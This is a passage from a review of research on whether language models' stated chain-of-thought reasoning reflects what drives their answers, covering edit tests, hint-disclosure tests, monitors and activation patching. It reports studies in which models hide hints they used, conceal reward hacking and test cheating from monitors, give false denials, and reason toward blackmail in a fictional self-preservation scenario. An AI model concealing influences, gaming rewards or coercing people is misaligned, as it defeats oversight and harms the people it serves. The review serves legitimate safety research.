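Patching may instead understate how much the answer depends on the stated step. As a control, the researchers also patched the prompt fact that the step came from, which should change the answer whenever patching works. This changed the answer in 83% of cases, fewer than the 88.2% for the text edit, so part of the gap between the two methods probably comes from patches that failed to carry the new name. The patch also leaves the old name in the text, where the layers before the patched one still process it. The paper puts the effect of patching the stated steps at about 96% of the 83% control result, but 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%. Either way, most of the larger model's steps affected its answer. The study covers two small models from one family, on a task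 that required them to write every step, and results could differ for real mathematics or programming.

Its figures also include only runs in which the model had answered correctly, which excludes more than half of the smaller model's runs. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this can distort a score. Let *A* be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit, and let *C* be 1 if the original answer was correct. Scoring only the correct runs shifts the result by

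Δ = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to occur together. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and edits work as expected in 60 of those 80 but in only 5 of the other 20. The score is 75% for the correct runs and 65% for all of them. The covariance is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08, and 0.08 / 0.80 gives the difference of 10 points.

In Pan and Pan's arithmetic tests, the shift was upward for all four models. For GLM-5.3, it was 7.4 points over 1,000 problems, and differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of it. Their remedy is to score every run, which is possible when a program can compute the right answer to the edited problem, as it can for Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookups.

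### Three modes in 16 frontier models

Patching requires access to a model's internals, but deleting a sentence from its stated reasoning only requires being able to send it text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports this test on 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. The six tasks were judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, sorting news by topic, solving school maths problems, and answering medical, common-sense and science questions, though not every model did all six.

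Their measure of necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that bring back the original answer when the model sees no other sentence of its reasoning. They combine the two as

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

so a model gets a high score if its answer needs most of the sentences and no single one is enough. They also compared accuracy with and without written steps, and sorted 22 combinations of model and task into three modes:

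| Mode | Accuracy gain from writing steps | Necessity | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Over 20 points | Over 20% | 7 | Nemotron-Ultra on maths: 43 points, 89% |
| Scaffolding | Over 20 points | 20% or less | 6 | Kimi-K2.5 on maths: 94 points, 1% |
| Decoration | 20 points or less | 20% or less | 9 | DeepSeek-V3.2 on reviews: −1 point, 11% |

GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on reviews, while o4-mini had 88% on both reviews and maths. Basu and Chakraborty attribute such differences to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which developers used for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They argue that writing "thinking" tokens was not enough to produce high necessity, because Grok-4 had a lower necessity on reviews with its reasoning mode on (1.4%) than with it off (7.2%).

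The low scores are hard to interpret because each probe shows the model the question again. GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about a review that said "very, very slow", and deleting any one of them left its verdict at "negative". Because the probe included the review, the model could judge it again without the missing sentence. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether GPT-5.4 used the sentences the first time. For models that hide their raw chain of thought, the deleted sentences also come from the visible reply, which the model may have written after reaching its answer in the hidden reasoning.

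Some of the high scores look like errors. When o4-mini saw a review together with one sentence of its own reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would have matched about half the time. Reordering the sentences changed its verdict in 91% of cases. A capable model is unlikely to read reviews this badly. The same pattern would appear if many probes returned no readable answer and the software counted each of these as a change.

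The study contains one confirmed error of this type. The program that extracted answers on the news task at first picked up topic words from the middle of Claude's reasoning. Fixing it raised Claude's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on that task (36% accuracy and 76% necessity) resemble Claude's before the fix, but Basu and Chakraborty attribute them to the model reaching wrong conclusions.

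The clearest case of scaffolding is doubtful for a similar reason. Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% of reviews right when asked for only a verdict, and 0% when the researchers reworded the request, again far below what guessing would achieve. The researchers take this to mean that Kimi can't answer without writing steps. But on maths, it got 2% right without steps, and a single sentence of its reasoning was enough to restore the answer 91% of the time.

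Low necessity could also mean that a text makes the same point several times. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation with a calculation. If a model has *k* separate routes to the answer, removing one step can break at most one of them, so they put necessity at no more than 1/*k*. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1%, they infer at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number. However, their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because deleting any single step leaves at least one route intact.

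A smaller experiment in the study is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. The researchers wrote some reviews with one clear signal and others with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. With conflicting signals, necessity rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. The probes were the same for both types of review, so their faults are less likely to explain the increase. These models seem to rely more on individual sentences when they have to weigh evidence.

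### How an edit can mislead

When an error is inserted into a model's reasoning, the answer may stay the same because the model notices the error and corrects it. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o. When the agent was made to start from a denial that people cause climate change, it still ended with almost the same answer as before. By Khanzadeh's measure, the answer failed to change in 96% of science cases and 20% of maths cases. These percentages may rest on few examples, since the paper mentions 500 questions in one place and an audit of 30 traces in another. Khanzadeh concludes that the stated reasoning is a "narrative veneer", but also reports that the agent often spotted the contradiction and returned to its original view, which it could do only by reading the altered step.

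Researchers can address this by counting explicit corrections separately from cases where the model continues as if nothing had changed. Using invented facts also helps because the model can't correct them from memory, although it may still retrieve them from the prompt.

An edit can also fail because it doesn't sound like the model. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the reasoning of models that had chosen blackmail. Sentences written by hand, or copied from another model or another run, had almost no effect. The researchers then had the model rewrite the sentence many times from the same point and kept the versions with the intended meaning. These versions had much larger effects,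 and some kinds of sentence eliminated the blackmail. If the researchers had tested only handwritten sentences, they would have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

When a study needs to introduce a particular error, the edited sentence should at least read naturally. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses edits that break the logic of the reasoning but keep the language coherent.

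Redundancy is a problem for any test that deletes a single step. Even if the original text makes a point only once, the model may make it again later when it continues. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content stayed away, and called the number of attempts needed the sentence's resilience. They then compared the model's decisions in two conditions:

importance = *D*[decisions when the content never appears ‖ decisions with the original sentence].

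*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Statements about self-preservation, such as the model's survival taking precedence over ethics, disappeared after one to four attempts and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had higher importance. Removing the self-preservation statements made almost no difference to what the model did, although a reader of the original text might well have attributed the blackmail to the model's wish to survive.

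When the model continues writing after an edit, its answer may also change by chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. To control for this, researchers can restart the model from the same point with the original step in place. If the answer changes in 15% of those runs and in 40% of the edited ones, the edit accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. Macar and colleagues ran 100 continuations for each sentence. Asking for an answer immediately after the edit removes the later text, which helps separate the step's direct effect from its effect on what the model writes next.

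Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, avoid counting changed answers by measuring how probable the original answer remains. They compare its probability after the real reasoning, *p*, with its probability *q* after some intervention:

score = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*).

One version of the test gives the model no reasoning text. Another gives it reasoning from an unrelated task, cut to the same number of tokens as the original, which is a good control because only the content differs, not the length. Liu and colleagues checked their measures on models they had trained to have known faults, such as writing in code or justifying an answer that was already in the prompt. They could tell these faults apart using the measures.

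The scores are easy to misread, though. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.91, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 0.83, even though the model would almost always give the same answer. This matters less for Liu and colleagues, because they compare each model with a healthy version of itself and don't interpret single scores.

Researchers can also go wrong by checking a measure of dependence against a different part of faithfulness, such as whether a model discloses that it followed a hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports that Qwen3-8B disclosed this 89.4% of the time and a version of DeepSeek-R1 54.3% of the time. A measure based on hiding the reasoning text from the answer ranked the two models in the opposite order, which the paper treats as a fault in the measure. The measure may be faulty, but a model can also disclose a hint while depending little on the rest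 of its text, or depend on its text without disclosing the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore tests whether removing the text changes the answer for chains that hint tests had classed as unfaithful.

### Training a model to use its text

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for text that is informative about its own output. For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* chains *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for output *oᵢ* compares its probability after its own chain with its average probability after all the chains:

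*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) [log P(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ P(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.16. If the output is equally likely after every chain, the reward is 0, because it makes no difference which chain the model wrote.

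The model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so the method also penalises changes in the outputs that follow a given chain. It doesn't require anyone to label good or bad behaviour. It aims to make the chain more useful to a monitor, which is a person or program that reads it for signs of misbehaviour. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that an informative chain is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract the information.

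Anwar and colleagues first trained a small model to cheat on programming tests and hide it. It cheated on 86.3% of problems, and a monitor reading its stated reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, it cheated on 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4%. Training another copy only to write equally long reasoning raised the detection rate to just 3.9%. By cutting the reasoning short, the researchers also found that it influenced the output more after the new training than before. The original model often described a general solution and then wrote a program with the expected test results built in. After the new training, the program matched the description more often.

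The evidence that the answer depends on the stated reasoning is weaker on other tasks. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting whether the model would comply, but the reasoning's measured influence on the answer did not increase. On hard science questions, for a model that earlier training had pushed to write briefly, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, but this difference could be due to chance. On ethical judgements, the share rose from 15% to 18%, but the text almost doubled in length and a smaller proportion of it affected the answer.

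*Faithfulness as Information Flow* keeps the usual reward for correct answers but changes which parts of the computation training can adjust. In its most consistent method, only the positions of the reasoning text directly contribute to parameter updates. The researchers tested this on arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a small Gemma model learned to follow the hint without mentioning it, and its answers came to depend more on the hint in the prompt than on the same number in its reasoning text. With the new method, the reasoning text influenced the answers at least about as much as the prompt did. On a code repair task, the model still cheated under the new method, but the cheating was visible in its reasoning much more often.

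Other attempts to make answers depend on the stated reasoning change the steps directly. Somov and colleagues trained models to prefer decisions that follow an edited record, and the models then did so substantially more often. *LIFT* (2025) replaces steps with counterfactual statements, measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls, and fine-tunes the model to increase the drop. Basu and Chakraborty rewarded a small model when deleting a step changed its answer. They report a better average reward than with other methods, but they did not measure whether the steps were necessary after training, so the trial doesn't show that dependence increased.

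It is unclear how ordinary training for correct answers affects the answer's dependence on the stated reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to such training, but they also cite work by Han and colleagues in which it reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that this training can make the reasoning text more useful to a monitor while often reducing attention from the answer to that text. Attention is how much information a transformer draws from each position, and it is only a rough guide to influence. Still, the finding is a reason to measure the text's usefulness to a monitor separately from its influence on the answer.

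Too much dependence on the stated reasoning could also be harmful. Rewarding a model every time its answer changes penalises it for noticing a planted mistake and correcting it. In Basu and Chakraborty's data, models with higher step scores were somewhat more likely to agree when told that their reasoning led to a wrong answer, but with only 11 models the correlation (0.53) was not statistically significant.

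## Testing whether the stated reasoning discloses what moved the answer

Disclosure is the part of faithfulness that concerns whether the stated reasoning mentions a factor known to have influenced the answer. Editing the reasoning can show that the answer depends on what the text contains, but not whether the text leaves something out. Suppose a user mentions that a professor favours option B, and the model writes half a page of chemistry and chooses B. Every step could be valid, and changing one could change the answer, even if the professor's opinion had led the model to argue for B and the text never mentioned it. Researchers usually test disclosure by introducing the factor themselves, so that they know what the text should mention.

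### The hint test

Researchers call the planted factor a hint or a cue. The basic test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. Ask them again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the questions on which the model's answer moved to the one in the cue.
4. Count how many of the texts for those questions mention the cue.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the cued option on 200 of them, and mentions the cue in its stated reasoning for 50 of those 200. The disclosure rate is 50 / 200 = 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the cue didn't switch the model's answer to the cued option, so there is nothing to disclose.

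Some of the 200 answers would have moved by chance, without the cue. If every question has four options, the researcher can estimate how many from the answers that moved to an option that was neither the original answer nor the cued one. Suppose 40 answers did this. Each question has two such options, so about 20 answers moved to each, and about 20 probably moved to the cued option by chance too. That leaves about 180 moves attributable to the cue. If none of the chance moves came with a mention of the cue, the corrected disclosure rate is 50 / 180, or about 28%.

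This correction assumes that random changes of answer are spread evenly over the options. That assumption fails when the cue gives the right answer, because a model that got a question wrong may well get it right on a second try without the cue. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on a training method for more faithful reasoning, avoids the problem by using only wrong hints, on questions the model had first answered correctly. Its questions are also open-ended, so a random guess will rarely match the hint.

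The test also requires the model's answers without the cue. In one analysis in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's answers agreed with the cue on 95 of 100 questions, but the model had given the same answer without the cue on 37 of those, so only 58 answers had changed.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt could sway a model's answers without appearing in its chain of thought. These features included a pattern in the position of the correct options and an opinion credited to an authority.

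In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six types of hint: someone's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern marking one option, an answer in the question's metadata, a leak of what the grader would accept, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Averaged over the types, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the more worrying hints, such as those involving unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

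Anthropic reports that the texts that omitted a hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving out hints to save space. Disclosure was also lower on harder questions. Training on difficult maths and coding problems at first raised disclosure by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on the other, but disclosure then levelled off at the 28% and 20% mentioned earlier.

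In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. The model learned to use the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments it admitted this less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a hint points to "fish" as the answer to a medical question about what increases cancer risk, and the model may write a long case for fish without mentioning the hint. The reward depended only on the answer, so leaving out the hint did not reduce it.

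The models could answer these multiple-choice questions without much written work. Anthropic noted that a harder task might force a model to write down its real reasoning.

### What counts as a mention

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers in the main comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the stated reasoning for each one disclosed the hint. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. For R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the version of R1 may have changed, and that the judge applied a broader definition of disclosure.

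Young also scored the same texts by having a program search for telltale phrases and a panel of three other models judge the texts in which the program found none.

| What the hint claims | Answers moved | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
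| The metadata list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor hint. The program accepted any text with a phrase like "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that cites the professor and then argues for the same option on other grounds passes the first check but may fail the second. The choice of scoring method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when scored by phrases and panel (98.9%), but seventh when scored by Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%). Young argues in a companion paper that a disclosure rate is therefore not an objective property of a model, and the rate is at least hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

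As in the earlier study of misleading hints, the models acknowledged the hint more often in their thinking text (about 87.5% of the time, by a rough keyword count) than in their final answers (28.6%). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, but a model that has learned to write short answers would also leave out the hint, along with most of its other working.

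Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps or harms. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. R1 may have had less to acknowledge when it could have solved the puzzle without the hint.

### Newer models and less obvious cues

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model got 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer, with a wrong answer planted in the metadata. They measured how often the model chose the planted answer without acknowledging it, then corrected for chance by subtracting how often it chose the same answer when it wasn't planted. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's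 Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5.

Some of GPT-5.5's silence may come from the summariser, and the same problem affects the Claude and Gemini models in the study.

How often a model followed the hint did not predict how often it concealed the hint. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but ranked in the middle for concealment, while GPT-5.5 concealed it most often but followed it only moderately often.

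When hints took some working out, most models' concealed use of them fell close to the level expected by chance. One version told the model to add two letters' places in the alphabet, counting from A = 0, and take the remainder after division by 4. With X and D, this is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves 2 and points to option C. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but almost always showed the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues point out that the other models may have been unable to decode the hints, or less inclined to follow them once they had to reason about them.

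A post by Dhoot about the experiment quotes Claude Opus 4.8 concluding that the answer should be A and then writing, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." The quote shows that the model was looking for arguments for D, but not why.

The team also compared successive training stages of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training on example answers, the model followed the hint on 19% of questions and concealed it in 43% of those cases. Its reasoning often reached the right answer, noted that the metadata conflicted with it, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model followed the hint less often (15%) but concealed it in a larger share of those cases (57%), and tended to present the hinted answer as one it had worked out itself. A final stage of training for correct answers reduced the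 rate of following the hint to 10% but did not significantly change the rate of concealment. These results come from one model family, and the team tested only simple hints.

Outside experiments, influences on a model's answer seldom look like a planted answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's leanings. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains signs that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as a search of the user's files. The researchers counted a case only if the model took no firm position on the same question without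 the cue.

They also required more than a mention. The text had to state a decision to adapt the answer to the user's preference. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the cue and *D* is the share of those whose text states this decision, then

unstated influence = *F* × (1 − *D*).

If a model follows the cue in half of all cases and its stated reasoning discloses this in 60% of those, it follows the cue without disclosing it in 20% of all cases (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

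All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when they could read it in a summary. Unstated influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that unstated influence from the user's message rose.

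Gema and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it ranked them correctly 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the stated reasoning raised its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained slightly more from the reasoning.

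### Contradictions without a planted cue

A model might disclose planted hints and still be influenced by things nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such influences using 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions, where the two questions in each pair need opposite answers.

Asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that the river is in India, north of the equator, and the salt flat is in Argentina, south of it. It correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. Across 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%. The order of the names affected the answer, but the stated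 reasoning didn't mention it in either example.

The researchers ran each question ten times and classed a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers across all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against this lean. By these criteria, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

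Reversing a question might also change which facts a model recalls, in which case its text could accurately report faulty recall. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs showed only a change of facts, such as two release dates for one film. In another 18%, the model kept its facts and changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. Ambiguous wording could also account for some unfaithful pairs. Stricter filtering reduced the range of rates across models from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous. The best models' rates are well below 2%, so ambiguity alone could account for them.

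They also found that some correct answers to competition maths problems rested on a leap in logic that the model didn't acknowledge. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one case for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. A reader can see without any test of disclosure that this step is invalid, but it also describes an examination that doesn't appear in the text.

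### Unfaithful or incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint is not enough to make a text unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any account in words must leave most of it out. The steps in the text may have contributed to the answer along with the hint, in which case the text is incomplete but not false.

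Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares next to the hinted option. In every setting, the hint test classed at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on these texts. Replacing the text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. Making Llama-3.2-3B unlearn single reasoning steps changed the answer for at least half of the texts on which they could run the test. The answer therefore depended on something in many of the texts, but a text can pass these tests without disclosing the hint.

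Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through a text that doesn't mention it. Let *x* be the plain question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* the text written without the hint and *c*ₕ the text written with it. If *P* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *P*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *P*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *P*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *P*(*x*, *c*).

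Suppose the hinted answer initially has a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the text written without it raises the probability to 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.25. Removing the hint but keeping the text written with it gives 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. For the metadata hint, which gives the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

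This is good evidence that such a text often influences the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards, but the text may still be a poor guide to what happened. In the cancer example, the long case for fish might be what leads the model to choose fish, and the reader would still not know that a hint had prompted it. In the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the text written under a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, adding a cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, which suggests that a cue can also influence the answer without going through the text.

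The most striking figure in the paper comes from a new measure, faithful@k. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question. If *n* of them moved to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint (*c* is now a count), then

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over the questions. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*, so this is the chance that at least one of *k* responses mentions the hint. For the professor's opinion, it reached almost 90% for the model Gemma-3-4b with 16 responses, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For the metadata and the black squares it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is due to tight limits on length.

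The measure can't support that conclusion, because a high score doesn't require any single text to be complete. If each response independently mentions the hint 25% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight does is

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90.

A reader of one response still has only a 25% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. A rate of 13% per response is enough to reach 89% with 16 responses. The experiment also gave the models more attempts without allowing longer responses, and in Chen and colleagues' study the texts that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

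Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that faithful@k picks out lucky runs. They reply that the score rises steadily with *k*, and that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint. But the score rises with *k* whenever mentions are possible, and it stays nearly flat if they are rare enough. If each response had a 0.1% chance of mentioning the hint, the score would be under 2% after 16 responses. The different curves may therefore reflect only different rates of mention. They do show that Gemma can name the professor's influence and often doesn't.

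The judge's errors add up in the same way. In the paper's check, only 36% of the texts that the judge marked as disclosing the hint did so, and the judge found 31% of the texts that did. If a judge wrongly marks a mention in 5% of texts that don't mention the hint, the chance of at least one false mention in 16 such texts is 56%. The flat curves for two of the hints suggest that such errors were rare there, but these errors may have raised the curves for the professor hint.

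### Mention, omission and denial

A mention of the cue lets a reader take it into account, but only the comparison with uncued runs can show that the cue decided the answer. The cue may also appear in the text with no acknowledgement that the model used it. Dhoot and colleagues found that between 48% and 76% of the OLMo texts their judge had classed as concealing the hint named the planted metadata somewhere, depending on the stage of training.

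An omission shows that someone who relied on the text alone would have missed the cue's influence. A single omission may not show even that, because the answer may have changed by chance. In the example with 1,000 questions, 150 texts didn't mention the cue, and in about 20 of those cases the cue probably had no influence. An omission also doesn't show why the cue is missing. The model may have had no written record of what influenced it, but that can't explain every omission. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" directly into models' reasoning. The insertions changed the answers, yet the models rarely disclosed them, and almost never did so when the inserted thought was extreme.

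Researchers can test a model's denial that something influenced its answer. Suppose the model writes that the professor's opinion played no part in its choice of B, but it chooses B in 90 of 100 runs with the opinion and in 10 of 100 without it. The denial is then very probably false for most of those 90 runs, yet a keyword search would count it as disclosure because it names the professor. A false denial does not prove that the model lied, because a model can misdescribe its own computation by repeating a standard explanation, as Claude did when it described how it added 36 and 59. To show that a model knowingly concealed an influence, researchers would need evidence from its activations that the network represented that influence while it wrote the denial.

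## Reading and altering the internal computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. The output contains no intermediate step, so evidence for either explanation has to come from the model's activations.

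The weakest claim about the activations is that they contain the information "Texas", which researchers test with probes. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so altering it changes the answer. The strongest is that the network uses it in a specific computation, in this case finding the state from the city and then the capital from the state. Researchers test the two stronger claims by altering the activations.

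### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and position, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high when the right answer is yes and low when it is no. The network itself stays the same. With more than two possible labels, the probe has a set of weights for each label and picks the one with the highest score.

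A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without controls. In a random-label control, researchers shuffle the labels before training so that the activations can't predict them. A probe that still does well has memorised its examples or benefits from a flaw in the test. In a wrong-span control, researchers train the probe on a part of the text that shouldn't hold the information. If the probe does equally well there, the information isn't specific to the passage they are studying.

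Even a probe that passes both controls may find something the network never computed. Suppose a network stores the last digits of two numbers, *a* and *b*, as plain quantities in its activations. A linear probe can then detect whether adding them produces a carry by testing whether *a* + *b* − 9.5 is positive. For 6 and 9 the result is 5.5, so there is a carry. The probe would be right every time even if the network had no representation of a carry, because the probe itself does the addition.

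### Patching and ablation

To find out whether the network uses some information, researchers have to change it. Ablation removes part of the computation by replacing its activations with zeros, with their average, or with values from another input. Activation patching uses values from a carefully chosen second run. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

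1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a prompt that lacks the relevant information.
3. In the patched run, the researchers swap one component's activations between the two and let the rest of the computation continue.

Putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests necessity, or whether the answer gets worse without the originals. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, or whether this component can restore the answer by itself. A sham control is a similar change that should not affect the answer. For example, if a component is thought to represent the US state, a researcher could patch in activations from a prompt about Houston, which is also in Texas.

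With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Run | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Dallas prompt | 0.80 |
| Oakland prompt | 0.05 |
| Dallas prompt, component from Oakland | 0.35 |
| Oakland prompt, component from Dallas | 0.20 |
| Dallas prompt, component from Houston | 0.74 |

Changing the whole prompt lowers the probability by 0.75. Patching in the component from the Oakland run lowers it by 0.45, or 60% of that drop, while the sham patch lowers it by 0.06, or 8%. The content of the component therefore accounts for about 52% of the full drop. Restoring the component in the Oakland run recovers only 0.15, or 20%, so the component contributes a lot to the answer but can't produce it without other parts of the network.

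Conversely, if two components both carry "Texas" and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, although restoring one brings the answer back. Makou and colleagues cite 2023 work in which McGrath and colleagues removed important components from a language model and the remaining components contributed more to compensate. If removing a component has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't normally use it. An effect can also mislead, especially if the replacement values are ones the network never produces, because the unusual values may themselves cause the damage.

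### Attribution graphs and the Dallas example

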